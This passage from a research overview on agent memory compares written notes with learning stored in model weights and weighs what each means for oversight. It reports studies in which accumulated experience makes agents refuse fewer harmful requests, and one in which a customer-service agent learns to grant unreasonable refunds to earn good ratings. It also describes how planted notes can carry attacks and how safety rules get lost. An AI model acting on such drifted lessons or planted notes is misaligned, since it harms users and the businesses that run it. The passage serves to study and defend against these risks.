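| Capacity | Almost unlimited storage, but the model can read only what fits in its window | Limited by the size of the model or add-on, but available without reading |
| Transfer to new tasks | Little in Continual-ARC | A saving of 29% to 40% on new puzzles |
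| Transfer to a new model | Carry over as text | Need training again |
| Cost per user | Kilobytes of storage, plus reading costs in every session | Tens of megabytes for an add-on, plus the training |
| Correction | Edit a line | Train again, with a risk to other knowledge |
| Deletion | Delete the note and any copies | Remove the whole add-on, or return to an earlier version |

Weights do worst in the last two rows. Han and colleagues rate external stores strongest for tracing where a memory came from and recording deletions, and memory inside the model weakest for auditing and deletion. Lenton and colleagues saved the add-on from every round, so they could return to any earlier version of the model. Doing so would remove a false lesson, but also everything the model learned afterwards. If several users share the weights, one person's information may also reach another, which Continual-ARC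 doesn't measure.

Developers can combine training with written notes. Engram trains a model to read notes well but leaves the facts in the notes. Lenton and colleagues expect to go further, with a thin harness that mainly gathers experience and continually trains it into the model. In that design it would make sense to keep the original transcripts, because if a lesson turned out to be wrong, a developer could remove the sessions it came from, though they would have to train a new add-on from the rest.

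## What would learned memory change for capability and oversight?

People who want agents to learn from experience often compare them with employees. After six months on the billing software, a human developer would rarely repeat an old mistake, process the monthly invoices much faster than at first, and often know what the owner wanted without asking. Notes already give agents some of these abilities, as Anthropic's database task showed. There is much less evidence that an agent can keep getting better at one job for months, and people disagree about what that would take.

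### Do agents need to learn on the job?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that agents need learned memory in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the podcast, such as one that picks clips from a transcript, and rated the models five out of ten at this work. Human editors improve because they notice what the audience likes and adjust, but a user can only reword a model's prompt. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then writing down the mistakes for the next student, who has never played.

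Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have replaced less than a quarter of white-collar employment. Nobody can check that forecast, because progress didn't stop. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The saxophone comparison works best for skills that are hard to put into words. It applies less well to a model that already has the skill and only needs to know what a particular audience likes. Even on Chen and colleagues' household tasks, written rules gave a small model more than half of the gain that training did.

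Two replies to the essay disagreed about how hard the problem is. A co-writer of the *AI 2027* scenario expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that something other than learning was holding AI back in most useful work.

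Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, stated the opposing view best in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that broad training already gives a model more skills than any one person has. Reading within the context window, he said, is a weaker, shorter-lived kind of on-the-job learning, but a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He thought these two abilities together "may just be enough". His main evidence was coding, where users rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it can read the code.

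Patel replied that code is unusual because a codebase records most of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have anything like it. Much of the dispute depends on how much of a job people have written down, or an agent could write down, because an agent with more of that record has less need for new weights. Amodei expected an AI video editor to study old edits and audience comments and to question the staff. He guessed that within one to three years it would match an editor with six months' experience. He also saw a good chance that researchers would solve on-the-job learning itself within a year or two.

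Other people take firmer positions. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks larger versions of current systems will end up indistinguishable from human learners. Richard Sutton, by contrast, believes the world is far too complex for any simulator, so agents must keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to build such agents, so he has a stake in the answer.

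Patel (2025) developed the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing out that the leading labs pay for practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. However, the labs may just be buying what works now. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel set out the full case for long contexts, including the idea that six months of work might one day fit in a single window, and then gave several reasons to doubt that this would be enough.

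One objection to long contexts is storage. Llama 3 70B builds up 320 kilobytes of working data for each token it reads, about 35 million times the roughly 0.075 bits per token that training stored in its weights. If six months of work came to 100 million tokens, the working data would fill 32 terabytes, though newer designs compress this data, so the real figure should be lower. Text notes avoid this problem because they take only a few bytes per token. Patel's objection to notes is that an agent can't build up new skills by passing them to itself.

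Patel also argues that some jobs give an agent few chances to practise. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same coding task, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company. In jobs like these, the agent has to learn from a few real attempts, but current training needs many. Cursor's code-completion model does learn from its users, but it learns a single skill from more than 400 million requests a day.

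Patel suggests on-policy self-distillation as a remedy. The teacher is the model with a whole work session in its context window, and the student is the same model without the session. Training pushes the student to match the teacher's predictions, which moves the lessons of the session into the weights. The method needs no outcome reward, but the teacher must have learned the right lesson. If a billing agent ended Monday wrongly believing that the tests were unreliable, training would move that belief into the weights too.

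The Continual-ARC results support Patel's view on skills, since trained weights helped with new puzzles and notes didn't, though that model was copying a stronger one. For facts and routines, good notes already do well. Unlike trained weights, notes also carry over when the model is replaced. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises the awkward question of what happens to on-the-job learning if the model resets every two months.

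### What can people still inspect?

Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, an agent might work with someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the model would absorb everything the agent had learned. This would be convenient, but the user would be approving a week of lessons without seeing any of them.

| What an overseer wants to do | Prompted notes | Notes from a trained policy | Experience in the weights |
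|---|---|---|---|
| See what the agent learned | Open the file | Open the file | Question the model and watch how it behaves |
| Find out why it kept or dropped something | Read the prompt, which explains part of it | Try similar cases and look for a pattern | Train again without a session and compare |
| Change the habit | Edit the prompt | Train again, or add a fixed rule to the harness | Train again |
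| Undo one lesson | Edit the note or restore an older copy | Edit the note or restore an older copy | Return to an earlier version, which also loses later lessons |

A trained policy still leaves readable notes, but an auditor can no longer learn much from the prompt about how the agent chooses them. In Memory-R1, the trained and untrained managers had the same instructions, yet the trained one kept the record of Andrew's first dog and the untrained one deleted it. Auditors also need the original transcripts to find out what the agent left out of its notes. The same is true of prompted memory, but there the developer can add a sentence to the prompt and try again.

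Keeping the weights fixed also protects a model from its users. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps learning afterward.

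Notes weaken those tests too. Developers usually test an agent with an empty notes folder, but the same agent can behave quite differently with six months of notes, even if its weights haven't changed.

### Does experience make agents less safe?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write harmful code. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

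The researchers also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. In another test, the researchers wrote the past experiences by hand. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business, while none of the models did so without memory. The researchers designed these cases to tempt the models, so the results show that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen in real use.

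The drop in refusals could have come from the longer prompt rather than the content of the notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, and they then replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that a web-browsing agent carried out.

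| | No notes | With notes | Same length, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues think this is because notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but never when to stop. Part of the effect, though, comes from the agent becoming more competent. In a household test, between 18% and 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so mainly because the notes fixed formatting errors that had kept the model from finishing. In those cases, the agent had looked safer than it was because it couldn't complete the harmful task.

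*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports the same pattern across five models and three benchmarks. Even expert-curated instructions led agents to take unsafe actions on harmful requests, and the problem grew as the agents refined their skills on harmless tasks.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing ordinary office work, with no harmful requests. They first ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company. Violations rose over time whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. To remove this effect, they froze copies of the memory at different sizes and tested the agent with each copy on the same questions. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory answered the same question safely.

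Violations usually increased as the memory grew. Memory designs that searched the whole history reached rates of 30% to 50% on synthetic data, while one that kept only recent material stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are much higher than an office would see because the researchers picked questions that made at least one design fail, but randomly chosen questions showed the same trend. In a typical failure, a medical assistant answers one diabetic patient with details from another's record.

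Their remedy depends on the notes being text. Before the agent answers, a separate check uses the question and the retrieved notes to predict whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in a university registrar's office. The reported scores imply that roughly half of its alarms in the medical office and 60% in the registrar's office were false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without its notes. This check can't work for a lesson in the weights, because the agent never retrieves it.

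*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, tested 400 threats at eight points in a session and found that agents were least safe at the start and became safer after a few ordinary tasks. The results may differ because earlier tasks in a session are usually unrelated to a harmful request, while a memory search retrieves the notes that best match the request, which may be instructions for doing something similar.

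The defences so far are partial. Shao and colleagues told their agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, but this only raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. When Zhao and colleagues let agents also store examples of refusing, the agents became safer but refused harmless requests more often. Checking each action before the agent took it worked better in the skills study. It reduced violations and kept the benefit of the skills.

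Prompted memory therefore already has this problem, but a developer can undo it by deleting the notes. Shao and colleagues also examined models that train themselves on tasks they generate, and every one became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. One computer-use agent lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided. For one small model, extra safety training after self-training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These models trained on generated tasks rather than memories of real work, but both kinds of training repeatedly change the weights.

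### How could an agent lose a safety rule?

Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 exchanges a day and regularly summarises its history. On the first day someone tells it never to call the production database directly. The rule is important but rarely comes up, so it may survive the first summary and disappear by the third. The example is hypothetical, but Zhang and colleagues found that lessons lost their conditions in the same way when they were repeatedly rewritten.

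Training could make this worse or better, depending on the reward. Suppose a developer trains the billing agent on pairs of sessions, none of which gives it a reason to touch the live database. Attempts then succeed equally often whether or not the agent keeps the rule, so training doesn't reinforce keeping it. If the reward also includes a bonus for a small memory store, as in Mem-α, dropping the rule earns a slightly higher reward. The studies that trained memory policies mostly scored them on answers or finished tasks, which wouldn't reveal a lost safety rule.

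A developer could add training tasks in which breaking an old rule is penalized, but these would cover only the rules someone thought of. Keeping such rules out of the agent's control is safer, either in a file that only people can edit or in a command that the harness always runs. In the billing project, the harness could refuse the agent access to the live database, regardless of what the agent remembered.

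### What if an outsider plants a note?

Prompted memory is already open to attack, because an agent that reads web pages, emails or other people's code may save something an attacker wrote. Ding and colleagues point out that such a note can sit unused until long after the attacker has gone, so checking the current request for signs of an attack doesn't help.

Agents are bad at screening what they take in. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools for later use. The best of six models refused 7.3% of the time. Telling the agent to refuse unsafe projects raised this to 69.0%. The test involved code rather than notes, but an agent that misses malicious code in a project it is adopting may well miss a false sentence in a long email.

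Developers can reduce the risk by recording where each note came from, keeping outside text from creating lasting notes without approval, and checking both each note and what the agent does with it. If a false note gets through, the record of where it came from lets someone remove everything else from the same source.

Training on those sessions would weaken this defence, because finding the bad session would no longer be enough to remove its effect. If many users share the weights, the planted lesson reaches all of them.

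### Can a person have their data deleted?

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many cases. If Marta, the accountant, requests this from a service that uses prompted memory, someone can search the store for Marta's name and delete the matching notes. But the extraction prompt may have turned Marta's preference into "The user wants the day first in dates", which a search for the name won't find. A dreaming pass may have merged other details into a summary, and the transcripts and search index may hold copies. Ding and colleagues write that deletion in many current systems changes what the agent retrieves without erasing the data, and warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. To erase Marta's data properly, a developer needs to know which notes came from which sessions.

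A trained memory policy makes deletion only a little harder as long as the facts stay in the notes, though the sessions used to train it may also contain personal data. Weight memory makes deletion much harder, because the developer has to repeat all the training since Marta's first message. If that message came halfway through the training, one deletion request might cost around $600 at Continual-ARC's prices. With shared weights, the developer would have to repeat the training for everyone.

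Pan, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Memory as Asset*, argue that people should own the memories that agents collect about them and decide who may use them. They note that users have little control once knowledge is inside a company's model. Their proposal is an early draft and depends on memories staying in separate records that someone can hand over or withdraw. Even after retraining, Marta would have trouble confirming that her data was gone. The developer can show that a folder no longer contains it, but a model that fails to answer one question about her may still reveal the data when asked differently.
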